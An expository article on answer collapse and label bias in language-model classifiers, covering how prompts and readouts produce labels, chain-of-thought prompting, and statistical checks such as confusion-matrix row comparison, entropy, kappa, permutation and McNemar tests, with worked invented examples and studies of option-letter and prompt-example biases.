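# Answer collapse in language model classifiers and the effect of chain-of-thought prompting

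## Language models as classifiers and what collapse onto one label means

In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) gave 1,000 short logic problems to the language model Qwen3.5-9B. The correct answers were "true", "false" and "unknown" in equal proportions, but the model chose "unknown" 999 times, as measured by the scores it assigned to the three answers.

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, or labels. In answer collapse, it gives nearly all inputs the same label, largely regardless of their content. Collapse is easy to miss because the classifier still returns a valid label for every input and even scores well on some test sets. The cause can also be unclear. The model may be unable to do the task, or it may have the information but a preference for one label word overrides it. An obvious remedy to try is to have the model reason in writing before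 it answers. Whether this helps depends a good deal on the task, the model and how researchers collect the answers.

### How a prompt turns a language model into a classifier

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A user can turn the model into a classifier by writing a prompt whose natural continuation is a label.

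In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) used a very simple prompt for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The prompt tells the model to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis and to answer in one word. It then lists the permitted labels, gives the two sentences and ends with "Answer:". The position after "Answer:" is the answer slot, where the next token should begin a label. In one item, the premise is "I knew him and liked and respected him" and the hypothesis is "I never knew the man". The gold label, meaning the label marked correct in the test data, is contradiction.

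A prompt like this, with no worked examples, is a zero-shot prompt. A few-shot prompt puts some labelled examples before the new item. Both methods are attractive because they don't require retraining the model, so someone can make a new classifier by writing a paragraph of text. Specialised training can still give better results. On MNLI, a standard inference dataset, the best of the five small models that Dikaios and colleagues prompted reached 80.9% accuracy, about ten points below an older model trained on the task.

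In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) define the prediction as the label y in Y with the highest probability p(y | x, C), where x is the input, C is the context (the instruction and any worked examples) and Y is the set of labels. Only x differs from one item to the next, but the probability also depends on C and on the words that serve as labels. If these favor a label, they favor it on every item. Label bias is a systematic preference of this kind, which does not come from the input, and collapse is its most extreme form.

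Whether a model collapses can depend on the prompt alone. On MNLI, Phi-4-mini gave a single label when its prompt contained one worked example, and Dikaios and colleagues found that its performance still collapsed with up to five. With fifteen, it reached 80.7% accuracy. A report of collapse should therefore specify the task, the prompt and how the label was obtained.

The procedure that turns model output into a label is the readout, and there are three common kinds:

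- **Token scores.** The researcher runs the model up to the answer slot and compares the probabilities of the tokens that stand for the labels, as *System1-Arena* (2026) does with the letters A, B, C and D.
- **Whole-string scores.** The researcher multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in each candidate answer (in practice, adds their logarithms) and takes the answer with the highest total.
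- **Generated text.** The model writes a reply, and a program searches it for a label.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that many commercial interfaces do not expose token probabilities. Evaluators then have to work from generated text, where the prompt format and the rules for extracting the answer add variation.

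### Answering at once and reasoning first

With direct prompting, the model gives the label immediately, whereas with chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting it writes out its reasoning first. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, a comparison of reasoning methods on text classification, describe the difference in terms of what the label depends on. Under direct prompting, the label comes from p(y | x), with the instruction taken as given. Under CoT prompting, the model first generates reasoning steps z, each conditional on the input and the earlier steps. The label then comes from p(y | x, z), so it depends on the model's own text as well as the input.

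One of the logic problems that Yan and colleagues used shows why this might matter. Mixed in with several distracting statements, it says that Ivo is a marn, every marn is a pavo, every pavo is a joto and every joto is bright. The question is whether Ivo is bright. Under direct prompting, the model has to work through the whole chain before it produces its first visible word. With CoT prompting, it can write down that Ivo is a pavo and then that Ivo is a joto, so only one step is left when it reaches the label. However, Guo and colleagues note that judgments of sentiment or sarcasm depend on context and tone and do not divide naturally into steps, so there is less reason to expect written reasoning to help with them.

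Reasoning models complicate the comparison between direct and chain-of-thought answers. They are trained, largely by reinforcement learning (which rewards successful outputs), to reason at length before answering, even when the prompt does not ask for it. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. A prompt that requests only a label may still produce thousands of tokens of reasoning, so the prompt's wording no longer shows whether the model answered directly. *System1-Arena* therefore reads the label probabilities of GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, after its reasoning message. For models that answer without reasoning, it reads them at the start of the reply.

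### A classifier that always answers "unknown"

Suppose a test set has 300 items, 100 each with the gold labels "true", "false" and "unknown", and a model answers "unknown" to all of them. A confusion matrix shows the number of items for each combination of gold and predicted label, with one row per gold label and one column per predicted label.

| Gold label | Predicted "true" | Predicted "false" | Predicted "unknown" |
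|---|---|---|---|
| true | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| false | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| unknown | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Correct answers lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Accuracy is their share of all items, which is 100 out of 300 here, or 33.3%.

Recall is the same calculation for a single row. It is the fraction of items with a given gold label to which the model gave that label. The model's recall is 1 for "unknown" and 0 for both "true" and "false". Precision is calculated down a column, and is the fraction of items given a label for which that label was right. The model's precision for "unknown" is 100 out of 300, or one third.

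The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. For "unknown", F1 is 2 × 1/3 × 1 / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5. For the other two labels it is 0, because the model correctly identified none of their cases. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the three F1 scores, (0.5 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.167.

A program that ignores the text and picks one of the three labels at random will also have an accuracy of about 33.3%, but its recall will be about one third for every label and its macro-F1 about 0.333, twice that of the collapsed model. On balanced data, chance-level accuracy can therefore result from either random guessing or collapse. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, make the same point for two labels, where a model that always gives the same word scores about 50%.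 They define collapse as the model outputting the same label whatever the query is.

On a test set of 1,000 messages, 950 with the gold label "no" and 50 with "yes", a model that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 95%. Its recall for "yes" is 0, so it misses every message the classifier is meant to find. A second model finds 40 of the 50 "yes" messages and wrongly labels 60 of the "no" messages as "yes". It is more useful, but its accuracy is lower, at 93%. Macro-F1 ranks the second model higher, at 0.748 compared with 0.487 for the model that always answers "no".

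### Patterns that resemble collapse

Most label bias is milder than collapse. *RBCorr* (2026) measured the fraction of predictions that each label received across a range of models. On yes/no questions, all of the models leaned moderately towards "no". On inference tasks with numbered options, the models generally leaned strongly towards option 1, and Llama 3.1 8B never chose option 2. A model that never uses one label has still not collapsed if it divides its answers among the other labels according to the text.

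The average probability a model assigns to a label is a poor guide to how often it chooses that label. Reif and Schwartz give the example of a model that assigns "yes" an average probability of 55% and "no" 45%. If the model clearly favors "yes" on some items and "no" on others, the labels may be nearly even. But if every item is close to 55 to 45, the model chooses "yes" every time. The slight preference becomes total collapse because choosing the most probable label discards the margin. Collapsed labels also don't prove that the underlying scores are uninformative, and Yan and colleagues recovered many correct answers from such scores.

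A lopsided set of predictions may also be correct. If the right label for 95% of messages is "no", a perfect classifier answers "no" 95% of the time. In SciTail, a set of science questions that Dikaios and colleagues used, 63.3% of items are labelled "neutral", so a model that always answered "neutral" would have an accuracy of 63.3% and a macro-F1 of 0.388. The weakest model in their comparison, Llama 3.2 3B, had a lower accuracy, averaging 61.4% at best, but a higher macro-F1 of 0.566. It performed poorly but had not collapsed, since it correctly identified a fair number of items with each label. Collapse on skewed data can be identified from the rare label's row in the confusion matrix, where a working classifier has at least some items on the diagonal.

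Confusion between two neighbouring labels can also inflate the share of predictions that one of them receives. On the same 300 logic items, a model might get 95 of the "true" items right and call the other five "unknown", label 70 of the "false" items "unknown", and get 90 of the "unknown" items right. "Unknown" would then make up 55% of its predictions, against 33.3% of the gold labels. But the model cannot be ignoring the text, because it gets almost all the "true" items right. Most of its errors are "false" items labelled "unknown".

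In fact-checking, *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that the line between "Refutes" and "Not Enough Information" was blurred in all the datasets it examined. Some of the blur is in the gold labels, because written guidelines do not always settle which of the two applies. On some of the datasets, label noise alone could account for differences of up to about five points of accuracy between systems. Confusion between these two labels may call for better definitions, but better definitions would not help a model that gives the same answer to every input.

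### Annotation, fact-checking and judging

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label the texts they study. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 93 papers on the practice. They found that 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions, but 48 of those 85 did not address validating the model. They also repeated 37 published annotation tasks with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the resulting labels. Even with the best models they tried, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong, and missed effects were more common than false ones. These figures cover labelling errors of every kind and don't isolate collapse, but collapse can also hide a real effect. If a model labels every speech in a collection "neutral", the data will show no difference in tone between parties, even if there is one.

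In fact-checking, a model that often answers "unknown" may be justifiably cautious or may just have a habit of giving that answer, and label counts alone are not enough to tell which. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge 500 claims from its own knowledge, and it answered "Not Enough Evidence" for 235 of them. A fact-checking system built on the same model, but with retrieved documents to consult, gave that verdict for only 12. Without documents, the model leaned strongly toward one label but did not collapse onto it, since more than half of the claims received some other verdict. The lean is not clearly a fault, because a model without documents often does lack the evidence.

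Language models also serve as judges that mark other models' responses as correct or incorrect. When a judge collapses onto one label, it distorts the measured accuracy of the model being judged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which a judge that calls every response correct gives a score of 100% regardless of the responses' true quality.

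Language model judges can come close to giving every item the same label. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. With those proportions, a judge that recognised exactly 96% of the valid feedback and caught 25% of the invalid feedback would be right about 90.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for one that approved everything.

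## Detecting collapse from confusion matrices and label counts

To diagnose collapse, we need to show that one label takes nearly all the predictions and that the predictions hardly change with the gold label. Accuracy alone can't show either. *Instruction Boundary* (Ling, Tang et al., 2025) tested GPT-3.5-turbo on reasoning problems with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown", where half the items had the gold label "unknown". The model scored 50.00% both when the prompt contained worked examples and when it suggested an answer. With worked examples, it was right on 99.38% of the true and false items and 0.63% of the unknown ones. It avoided "unknown" but separated "true" from "false" almost perfectly, so it had not collapsed. With a suggested answer, it was right on every unknown item and wrong on all the others, which is the pattern that collapse onto "unknown" produces.

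### Counting labels and comparing rows

The check has four steps:

1. Count the share of predictions that each label receives. Put replies with no usable label in a category of their own, because parsing errors can imitate collapse.
2. Divide each row of the confusion matrix by its total, so that the row shows how the model's answers were distributed for one gold label.
3. Compare the rows with each other.
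4. Test whether the differences between rows are larger than chance would produce.

The third step matters most. If a model ignores the text, the gold label cannot affect its answer, so every row should have the same distribution of answers, apart from chance variation. Collapse therefore appears as nearly identical rows with nearly all answers in one column. A model that guesses at random also has nearly identical rows, but its answers are not concentrated in one column.

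Papers differ in how they lay out the confusion matrix. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) puts predictions in the rows and gold labels in the columns, so a collapsed model's counts fall in one row.

A full column can also come from a fault in the evaluation code. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), a trained network that sorted records of game play into nine classes put every game played by Llama 3.3-70B into a single class. As a control, the researchers ran games by Llama 3.1-8B through the same code. All nine classes appeared, and the most frequent accounted for only 14% to 19% of the games, so the code was not the cause.

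### Three matrices with the same accuracy

Suppose a test set has 300 items, of which 60 have the gold label "true", 60 "false" and 180 "unknown". Three models each get 180 items right, an accuracy of 60%. The percentages in brackets are shares of the row total.

The first model has collapsed:

| Gold label | Predicted "true" | Predicted "false" | Predicted "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | 0 | 0 | 60 (100%) |
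| false | 0 | 0 | 60 (100%) |
| unknown | 0 | 0 | 180 (100%) |

The second confuses two labels:

| Gold label | Predicted "true" | Predicted "false" | Predicted "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | 30 (50%) | 27 (45%) | 3 (5%) |
| false | 27 (45%) | 30 (50%) | 3 (5%) |
| unknown | 30 (17%) | 30 (17%) | 120 (67%) |

The third overuses "unknown":

| Gold label | Predicted "true" | Predicted "false" | Predicted "unknown" |
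|---|---|---|---|
| true | 15 (25%) | 0 | 45 (75%) |
| false | 0 | 15 (25%) | 45 (75%) |
| unknown | 15 (8%) | 15 (8%) | 150 (83%) |

The total variation distance is a convenient way to compare two rows. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares, which equals the fraction of answers that would have to change to turn one row into the other. The distance is 0 for every pair of rows in the first matrix.

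In the second matrix, the "true" and "false" rows are only 0.05 apart, but each is 0.62 from the "unknown" row. The model can usually tell whether a problem has a definite answer, but it does little better than chance at choosing between "true" and "false".

In the third matrix, the model uses the text but gives a definite answer too rarely. "Unknown" receives 80% of the predictions, which makes the matrix look more like collapse, but the "true" and "false" rows are 0.25 apart. The model gave a definite answer to 30 of the items that had one, and all 30 answers were correct.

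### Measures of concentration and dependence

Some measures use only the label counts and show how concentrated the predictions are. Others use the whole confusion matrix and show how much the predictions depend on the gold label. In the formulas below, q(j) is label j's share of the predictions and p(j) is its share of the gold labels.

The largest label share is simply the highest q(j). Entropy takes all the labels into account:

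H = −Σ q(j) ln q(j)

A label with no predictions adds nothing to the sum. H is 0 when all predictions have the same label and reaches its maximum when they are spread evenly across the labels. exp(H) is easier to interpret because it gives the effective number of labels in use, such as 3 for an even three-way split. For the model that answered "unknown" 999 times in 1,000, H is 0.0079 and exp(H) is about 1.01.

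The total variation distance between the predicted and gold label shares, ½ Σ |q(j) − p(j)|, measures how much the model overuses and underuses labels. It can be small even under complete collapse. If 95% of the gold labels are "no", a model that always answers "no" has a distance of only 0.05.

Cohen's kappa compares accuracy with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c), where c = Σ p(j) q(j)

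The chance term c is the average accuracy a model would have if it kept its label counts but assigned the labels to texts at random. A collapsed model gives a single label, so c and the model's accuracy both equal that label's gold share, and the numerator is 0.

Mutual information measures how much a prediction reveals about the gold label. If r(i, j) is the fraction of all items with gold label i and prediction j, then:

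I = Σ r(i, j) ln [ r(i, j) / (p(i) q(j)) ]

Under complete collapse, every nonzero r(i, j) equals p(i) q(j), so each logarithm is 0 and so is I.

| Measure | Collapse | Two confused labels | Overuse of "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Largest label share | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Entropy H | 0 | 1.08 | 0.64 |
| Effective number of labels, exp(H) | 1.00 | 2.95 | 1.89 |
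| Distance from gold shares | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mean recall across labels | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

A model has collapsed when its effective number of labels is near 1 and its kappa is near 0. Both measures are needed. Kappa and mutual information are close to 0 for a random guesser as well as for a collapsed model, but the guesser's effective number of labels is close to 3. A perfect classifier on the test set with 95% "no" has an effective number of labels of only 1.22, but its kappa is 1.

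*100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful* (Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno, 2014) connects the two kinds of measure. It treats exp(H) of the gold labels as the effective number of classes, and divides it by exp(I) to get the effective number that remains once the prediction is known. In the example, the gold labels amount to 2.59 effective classes. Knowing the prediction leaves this number at 2.59 for the collapsed model, but reduces it to 2.08 for the second model and 2.40 for the third.

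The same authors generated possible confusion matrices for two, three and four classes. At every level of accuracy, they found some in which the predictions carried little or no information about the gold label. They also reanalysed a competition in which systems used brain recordings to identify which video a person was watching. The winner had the highest accuracy, 68.0%, but ranked third on how much information its predictions carried, behind systems with accuracies of 62.2% and 63.2%.

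Kappa changes with the proportions of the labels, so its values are hard to compare across test sets with different proportions. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) constructed two tables of 100 items, each with 85% agreement. Kappa was 0.70 in the table with balanced totals and 0.32 in the one with skewed totals. Opitz shows that rescaling the matrix to give every gold label equal weight makes kappa equal to (R − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n), where R is the mean recall across labels and n is the number of labels.

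Mean recall, often called balanced accuracy, is useful on its own because any model that ignores the input has an expected score of 1/n. Macro-F1 has no such fixed baseline. Opitz notes that its chance level reaches 1/n only when the predicted shares match the gold shares. This explains why the collapsed model in the earlier balanced example had half the macro-F1 of a random guesser.

Software can also hide a collapse. The Matthews correlation coefficient, a relative of kappa, is undefined when a model predicts only one label, because its formula divides zero by zero. Baygin and colleagues point out that scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, returns 0 instead. For the precision of a label the model never predicted, scikit-learn returns 0, 1 or an undefined value, depending on one setting. A published confusion matrix avoids these ambiguities.

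### Bias scores from probabilities and recall

Reif and Schwartz argue that researchers should measure label bias directly instead of inferring it from performance, and they propose two measures. A correction might improve accuracy but leave substantial bias, or it might remove most of the bias with little effect on accuracy.

BiasScore uses the model's probabilities. For each gold label, the researcher takes held-out items with that label and averages the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer. The researcher then averages the results across gold labels with equal weight, which gives an overall mean probability m(y) for each answer y. The score is the total variation distance between these means and an even split over the K labels:

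BiasScore = ½ Σ |m(y) − 1/K|

Averaging within each gold label first keeps an imbalanced test set from counting as bias in the model. With three labels, the score ranges from 0 to 0.67.

The second measure, the relative standard deviation of class-wise accuracy (RSD), uses the predicted labels:

RSD = √[ (1/K) Σ (aᵢ − a)² ] / a

Here aᵢ is the recall for label i and a is the accuracy on the whole test set. RSD is low when the model does about equally well on every label. In the three example matrices, RSD is 0.90 for collapse, 0.15 for the two confused labels and 0.53 for overuse of "unknown".

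Complete collapse on a balanced test set gives an RSD of 1.00 with two labels and 1.41 with three, so values from tasks with different numbers of labels are not directly comparable. RSD also does not reflect confusion that affects two labels equally. For example, the second model has by far the lowest RSD of the three, although it can barely separate "true" from "false".

Reif and Schwartz recommend reporting both measures because each can reveal a bias that the other misses. For the model described earlier that gives "yes" a 55% probability on every item, BiasScore is 0.05 but RSD on balanced data is 1.00. In their tests of ten models on 279 tasks, models trained to follow instructions had lower RSD than their base versions but often a higher BiasScore. For the Llama-2 models, RSD was at least 0.6 with two or fewer worked examples in the prompt and about 0.4 with eight.

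Guo and Yuan use another score-based check for tasks with two labels. They define separation as the log-odds of the two label words at the answer slot, ln [P(first word) / P(second word)]. A separation of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1. Across 1,502 conditions, a separation above 3 or below −3 identified collapsed output with 92.5% precision and 84.7% recall. The check needs no gold labels and one pass through the model per item, so it suits quick screening before a full evaluation. It should not replace counting the labels a model produces, because it misses some collapsed conditions and flags some that have not collapsed.

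### Grades of severity

Guo and Yuan also divide results into four grades. Their cut-offs apply to balanced test sets with two label words, one of which they call positive.

| Grade | Share of answers with the positive word | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard collapse | at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, in every condition tested for that model and word pair | at most 0.55 |
| Collapse | at most 0.20 or at least 0.80 | at most 0.60 |
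| Drift | at most 0.35 or at least 0.65 | at least 0.70 |
| Healthy | strictly between 0.35 and 0.65 | at least 0.85 |

Drift means the model leans towards one word but still answers well. Guo and Yuan call it functional if accuracy is within 0.05 of the highest value possible with that lean. On balanced data, a model that gives the positive word for a share p of the items can have an accuracy of at most 0.5 + min(p, 1 − p). If p = 0.80, the maximum is 0.70.

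The grades do not cover every result. For example, a model that uses the two words equally often but has an accuracy of 0.60 fits none of them. The researchers chose the boundaries after looking at the distribution of their results, and moving any one boundary by 0.05 changed the grade of at most 7.0% of conditions.

These numbers must change for three labels, where an even share and chance accuracy on balanced data are both 1/3. The binary accuracy limit of 0.60 would include models that are well above chance in a three-way task. If one label takes a share s above 1/3, the accuracy ceiling becomes 1/3 + (1 − s), which is 0.53 for s = 0.80 and 0.38 for s = 0.95.

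In the binary scheme, the accuracy limit for collapse is 0.60, halfway between chance (0.50) and the highest accuracy possible when one label makes up 0.80 of predictions (0.70). For three balanced labels, the same rule would require a largest share of at least 0.80 and an accuracy of at most 0.43. For hard collapse, the binary limit of 0.55 is the highest accuracy possible at a share of 0.95, and the three-way equivalent is a share of at least 0.95 and an accuracy of at most 0.38. These three-way limits are only adapted from the binary rule, and Guo and Yuan did not test them. If the gold labels are uneven, kappa is a better second condition than accuracy, because chance accuracy then depends on which label the model prefers.

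For four labels, Guo and Yuan set thresholds on the largest label share before collecting the data: 0.70 for collapse, 0.625 for drift, 0.55 for a grey zone and 0.40 for healthy results. These thresholds do not account for accuracy, so correct predictions on an uneven test set could count as collapse. A three-label version should use thresholds fixed in advance and report the gold label shares, the largest predicted share and a measure of dependence.

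### Could the remaining signal be chance?

Even when a model ignores the text, the rows of its confusion matrix will differ slightly by chance if it gives more than one label. A permutation check shows how large such differences tend to be. The researcher randomly shuffles the model's predictions among the items, which preserves each label's total count but removes any connection between prediction and item. The researcher then recalculates accuracy, kappa or mutual information, and repeats the process many times. If b of R shuffles give a value at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1) / (R + 1).

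In the third example matrix, shuffled predictions would be right on 156 items on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.7. The model was right on 180, more than four standard deviations above that average, so its answers clearly depend on the items. For the fully collapsed model, every shuffle produces the same matrix, so the p-value is 1.

Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, study a test of this kind that permutes the labels in the data to check whether a classifier has found a real class structure. *Statistical independence for the evaluation of classifier-based diagnosis* takes a Bayesian approach to the same problem, comparing the probability that predictions and gold labels are independent with the probability that they are dependent.

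In a permutation check on thousands of items, even a trivial dependence can be statistically significant, so the p-value should be reported alongside kappa or mutual information. When collapse is nearly total, the check may be unable to detect dependence. If a model answers "unknown" 999 times and "true" once on a balanced three-label set, the single "true" has about a one in three chance of being correct under shuffling, so no outcome could give a small p-value. In that case, the label counts already show how little the model varies its answers.

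The permutation check also detects only whether the model's answers depend on the gold label. If a model answers "true" to long texts and "false" to short ones, and length is unrelated to the right answer, its kappa will be near 0 and the check will find nothing. The model is still responding to the text, so its fault is different from collapse. When the prompt is fixed and the model always picks its most probable answer, any variation in its answers must come from the input.

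### Small test sets

Label shares from a small sample are uncertain. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, makes this visible. Baygin and colleagues calculate it for an observed proportion of 95% at three sample sizes:

| Observed count | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 38 of 40 | 83.5% to 98.6% |
| 380 of 400 | 92.4% to 96.7% |
| 3,800 of 4,000 | 94.3% to 95.6% |

Their example concerns accuracy, but the same arithmetic applies to a label's share of the answers. If a model gives one label to 38 of 40 items, that label's long-run share could be close to 84% or close to 99%, so the sample is too small to show whether it meets a 95% threshold. At 200 items, the number Guo and Yuan used per condition, the standard error of a share is at most about 3.5 percentage points.

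Recall is hard to estimate for rare gold labels because their rows contain few items. If a model correctly identifies none of 10 items with a rare label, the Wilson interval for its recall still extends to 28%. With none of 60, it extends to 6%. A test set for detecting collapse therefore needs enough items in each row, however large its overall total.

The intervals also assume that items are independent. Many logic datasets contain several problems built from the same template, and a model may treat them alike. Baygin and colleagues illustrate the effect with 700 measurements from 10 invented participants. Treating the measurements as independent gave an interval for accuracy of 82.9% to 88.1%. Resampling whole participants widened it to 67.7% to 91.6%. For template-based problems, the researcher can likewise resample whole templates. Resampling also provides intervals for kappa, entropy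 and mutual information, which have no equally simple formula.

### Comparing label shares under two prompts

To find out whether a new prompt changes a model's label preferences, researchers usually run the old and new prompts on the same items. This makes the two sets of answers paired, so a test for independent samples is unsuitable. The Stuart–Maxwell test compares paired label shares when there are three or more labels. It uses a table that cross-tabulates the two sets of predictions, without the gold labels.

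| Label under prompt 1 | "true" under prompt 2 | "false" under prompt 2 | "unknown" under prompt 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 50 | 5 | 25 | 80 |
| false | 5 | 45 | 30 | 80 |
| unknown | 10 | 10 | 120 | 140 |
| Total | 65 | 60 | 175 | 300 |

In this invented example, "unknown" rises from 140 predictions to 175. The test uses the differences in totals for all labels but one, since the last difference follows from the others. For "true" and "false" they are d = (15, 20). It then needs a matrix S that describes how much these differences would vary by chance. Each diagonal entry of S is the number of items that received the label under exactly one prompt, here 45 for "true" and 50 for "false". The off-diagonal entry is minus the number of items that switched between the two labels, here −10. The test statistic is:

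χ² = dᵀ S⁻¹ d = 16.4

With two degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.0003, so a difference this large would be very unlikely if the prompts produced the same label shares. Items that received the same label under both prompts do not affect the statistic. The researcher should leave out any label that neither prompt produces, because otherwise S may have no inverse.

McNemar's test can then show which label changed, by reducing the table to one label against the rest. Under prompt 2, 55 items moved to "unknown" and 20 moved away from it, which gives (55 − 20)² / (55 + 20) = 16.3 and a p-value of about 0.00005. *Neurosurgical literature classification* compares automated classifiers with human readers using Stuart–Maxwell for the overall label shares, McNemar for each category, and kappa for agreement on individual papers.

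Agreement needs its own measure because label shares can stay the same while individual answers change. If 50 items move from "true" to "false" and 50 others move from "false" to "true", the shares don't change and the Stuart–Maxwell statistic is 0. A change in shares is also not necessarily an improvement. A prompt that replaces collapse onto "unknown" with random guessing will produce a very small p-value, but kappa against the gold labels will stay near 0.

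### Tasks that allow several labels per item

In a multi-label task, an item can have several labels at once or none, so an ordinary confusion matrix no longer fits. The researcher can instead make a two-by-two table for each label, recording whether the label was present in the gold data and whether the model predicted it. Suppose a model labels 500 customer messages as follows:

| Label | True frequency | Predicted frequency | Predicted when present | Predicted when absent |
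|---|---|---|---|---|
| billing | 150 (30%) | 145 (29%) | 120 of 150 (80%) | 25 of 350 (7%) |
| delivery | 100 (20%) | 50 (10%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 10 of 400 (3%) |
| other | 75 (15%) | 460 (92%) | 72 of 75 (96%) | 388 of 425 (91%) |

The first two columns of figures show that the model predicts "delivery" half as often as it should and "other" about six times as often as it should. The last two columns correspond to the rows of an ordinary confusion matrix. For "other" they are almost equal, at 96% and 91%, so the model applies this label almost regardless of the message. It has collapsed on that label, even though its answers for "billing" are reasonably good. Another warning sign is that the model predicts an average of 1.31 labels per message, while the gold data has 0.65.

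McNemar's test also applies here, with the model's predictions paired against the gold labels. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* gives the null hypothesis that both members of the pair have the same overall probability of a positive result. The statistic depends only on the false positives and false negatives. For "delivery" it is (10 − 60)² / (10 + 60) = 35.7, which is strong evidence that the model underuses the label. For "billing", the 25 false positives and 30 false negatives nearly cancel, so the statistic is only 0.45 even though the model made 55 errors on that label. A low statistic therefore doesn't show that the labelling is accurate.

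When a task has many labels, testing each one means running many tests, and some will appear significant by chance. *Concordance Between Survey and Electronic Health Record Data* compared two sources of information on 23 health attributes, using a McNemar test for each. To account for the number of tests, it divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 23, which gave a threshold of about 0.002.

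## Preferences that come from label words, prompt examples and training

A confusion matrix can show that a model gives one label too often, but not why. The label word may be more probable than the other labels before the model reads any input. The examples in the prompt may favor it, or training may have made it a default. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one and hold everything else constant, and some studies do this much more strictly than others.

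### Three biases in GPT-3

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) described three biases that later work still starts from. Its experiments mainly used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In one experiment, the prompt contained four labelled film reviews followed by a new review to classify as positive or negative. Changing only the order of the four examples could raise the smallest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

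Majority label bias is a model's tendency to repeat the label that appears most often among the examples in its prompt. With a single example, GPT-3 frequently repeated that example's label. On DBPedia, a dataset with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. The bias also appeared when GPT-3 had to complete factual statements. Given four examples, it repeated one of their answers 50.2% of the time, although a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time.

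Recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh the most common answer among the examples. When the prompt had three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

Common token bias is a preference for words that are frequent in the text the model was trained on. DBPedia has equal numbers of items for each topic, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". GPT-3 tended to choose label names more often when they were more common on the web, with a correlation of 0.67 across the 14 topics.

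In their experiments on the first two biases, Zhao and colleagues changed only the examples or their order, so those changes must have caused the difference in predictions. The evidence for common token bias is a correlation, and "book" and "artist" differ in more than frequency. For instance, an article about a writer may mention many books, which could make the model more likely to answer "book" however common the word is.

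These biases can reinforce or offset a preference the model already has, so the effect of unbalanced examples depends on which way the model leaned beforehand. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) studied a language model judge that already leaned towards answering "yes" (the response is acceptable). Examples skewed towards acceptance greatly increased its "yes" verdicts. An equal skew towards rejection had little effect, and the judge's verdicts continued to track those of human annotators.

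### Option letters and option positions

Many prompts list the possible answers as lettered options and ask for a letter. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models in this format. On 1,000 questions with correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5-turbo chose C 32.3% of the time. In a separate test, moving every correct answer to A raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving every correct answer to D lowered it to 41.2%.

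Models of different sizes in the same family preferred different letters, even though they had the same training data. This is evidence against the simple explanation that models prefer whichever letter was most often correct in their training data. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the data interact with model size and other training choices.

It is hard to tell whether a model prefers a letter or a place in the list, because the usual format always puts A first and D last. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a small case in which a system answered 50 questions and chose D 22 times, about twice as often as expected. With only one ordering, this could have been a preference for the letter D or for the last option. A classification prompt that always lists "A. true, B. false, C. unknown" adds a third possibility, because the model may also prefer the word "unknown".

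Zheng and colleagues ran two tests to separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position. They measured bias as the standard deviation of recall across the options, in percentage points, which is 0 when a model does equally well wherever the correct answer is.

First, they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Each letter could appear in any position, so a preference for position alone should no longer favor any letter. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, the bias fell only from 5.5 to 5.1. Second, they removed the letters and asked for the option itself, and the bias fell to 1.0. They concluded that most of the bias came from the letters, and that position had a smaller and less regular effect. Some models still showed a pronounced bias without letters, and for two Llama 2 models the bias rose slightly on some tests.

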